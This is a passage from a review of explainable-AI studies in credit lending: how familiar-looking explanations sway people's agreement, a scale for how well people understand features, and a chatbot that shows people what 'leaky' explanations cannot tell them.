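They also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles that listed only age and education. Each profile came with a prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered more. The researchers created the predictions and highlights themselves. For 106 participants, they replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B".

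People who could not see the feature names agreed with 70.6 per cent of the predictions, compared with 54.3 per cent for people who could see them. Half of the predictions were surprising, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree, and people who knew what the features were could notice this.

Before the task, 70 of the participants who saw the names had said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often they agreed:

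| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As they would expect | Education | 90.7% |
| As they would expect | Age | 83.6% |
| Surprising | Age | 25.0% |
| Surprising | Education | 22.1% |

Agreement depended most on whether the prediction fitted people's beliefs. In the first two rows, the predictions were the same and only the highlight differed, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanation. People agreed seven points more often when it highlighted the feature they already considered important.

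The highlights contained no information about how a real model worked, so the extra agreement was not a sign of better understanding. It implies that people can be persuaded by a reason just because it looks familiar, which is the danger Jacovi and Goldberg see in plausible explanations. A lender could make refusals more acceptable by always citing debt, whatever its model had based the decision on. The effect was small, though, and the experiment measured only agreement, not whether people's judgements were correct. Chen and colleagues regard it as support for their theory, not a direct test of the theorems.

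### Whether readers know what the features mean

Applicants also need to know what the words in a letter refer to. Most people understand "income", but a reason such as "character" could mean many things. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire that measures how well people think they understand a feature. A lender could use it before training a model and favour features that applicants find clear.

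The researchers drafted the questions from earlier work and revised them after interviews with six experts, two small focus groups and a pilot study with 89 people. They then asked 1,440 people to each rate three of nine features from lending, hiring and medicine, including debt, credit score and tumour stage. They used half of the data to select the questions and the other half to check that the selected questions still grouped together in the same way.

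The final version has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categories, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They cover two topics:

- Understanding and measurement: whether people know what the feature is and how to read its values. One statement is "I know what this feature measures."
- Relation to the outcome: whether the feature seems a sensible basis for the prediction. One statement is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome."

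The second topic mixes understanding with approval. Someone may understand why a lender would use postcodes to predict default and still think it unfair, which would lower the score. Rossberg and colleagues set aside a focus group's proposal to rate the fairness of features because they considered fairness separate from understanding. A lender that only wants to know whether applicants understand a feature should look at the first topic on its own.

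The scale's developers make clear that it measures perceived understanding. Their statistics show that the answers form two coherent groups, but they don't show that people with high scores know what a feature means. A lender could add a simple test, such as asking whether 85 per cent is a high or low share of available credit to use.

### Conclusions an explanation does not support

People can understand every word of an explanation and still draw false conclusions from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with a neural network trained on six features of the FICO data. They told participants that the network scored applications for a higher credit card limit.

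The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. For each explanation, they asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if the value rose, and what the applicant could change to raise the score. None of the three explanations contains enough information to answer all four questions.

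The participants generally read the information on display correctly. When it didn't answer a question, they seldom noticed and instead made assumptions:

- All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape or steepness of its curve.
- Seven thought that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important ones for the current score.
- Four used SHAP scores to work out how changing a feature would affect the score.

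The refused loan shows why the last two are mistakes. According to the counterfactual, the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, but debt has a larger SHAP score than income. A higher income would also have lowered the risk by 0.27, while the SHAP score for income is only 0.15.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because readers can't interpret them correctly without knowing details that the explanations hide. More explanations did not reliably help. When participants saw all three together, they often relied on a favourite and either took the others as confirmation or ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also failed to correct many of the original mistakes, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

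The researchers therefore built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If not, it says why and then shows one that can.

They tested it on 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or the curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second had a limited chatbot that explained why a question was out of reach but didn't answer it. The third had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without any chatbot. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer when it was right:

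| Help received | SHAP scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

For both kinds of explanation, Navigator users also scored about 13 percentage points higher than people without a chatbot on the questions that could be answered from the explanation, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" to everything.

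Part of the gain may come from practice, because people with the Navigator spent about six minutes longer on the study and had already asked about similar cases. The test followed immediately, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasts. Navigator users still wrongly answered more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not settle.

The problem seems to be common outside test questions too. In the chat records, more than three quarters of what people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation they were shown. People in all three groups rated the explanations about equally easy to understand, so the ratings would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.
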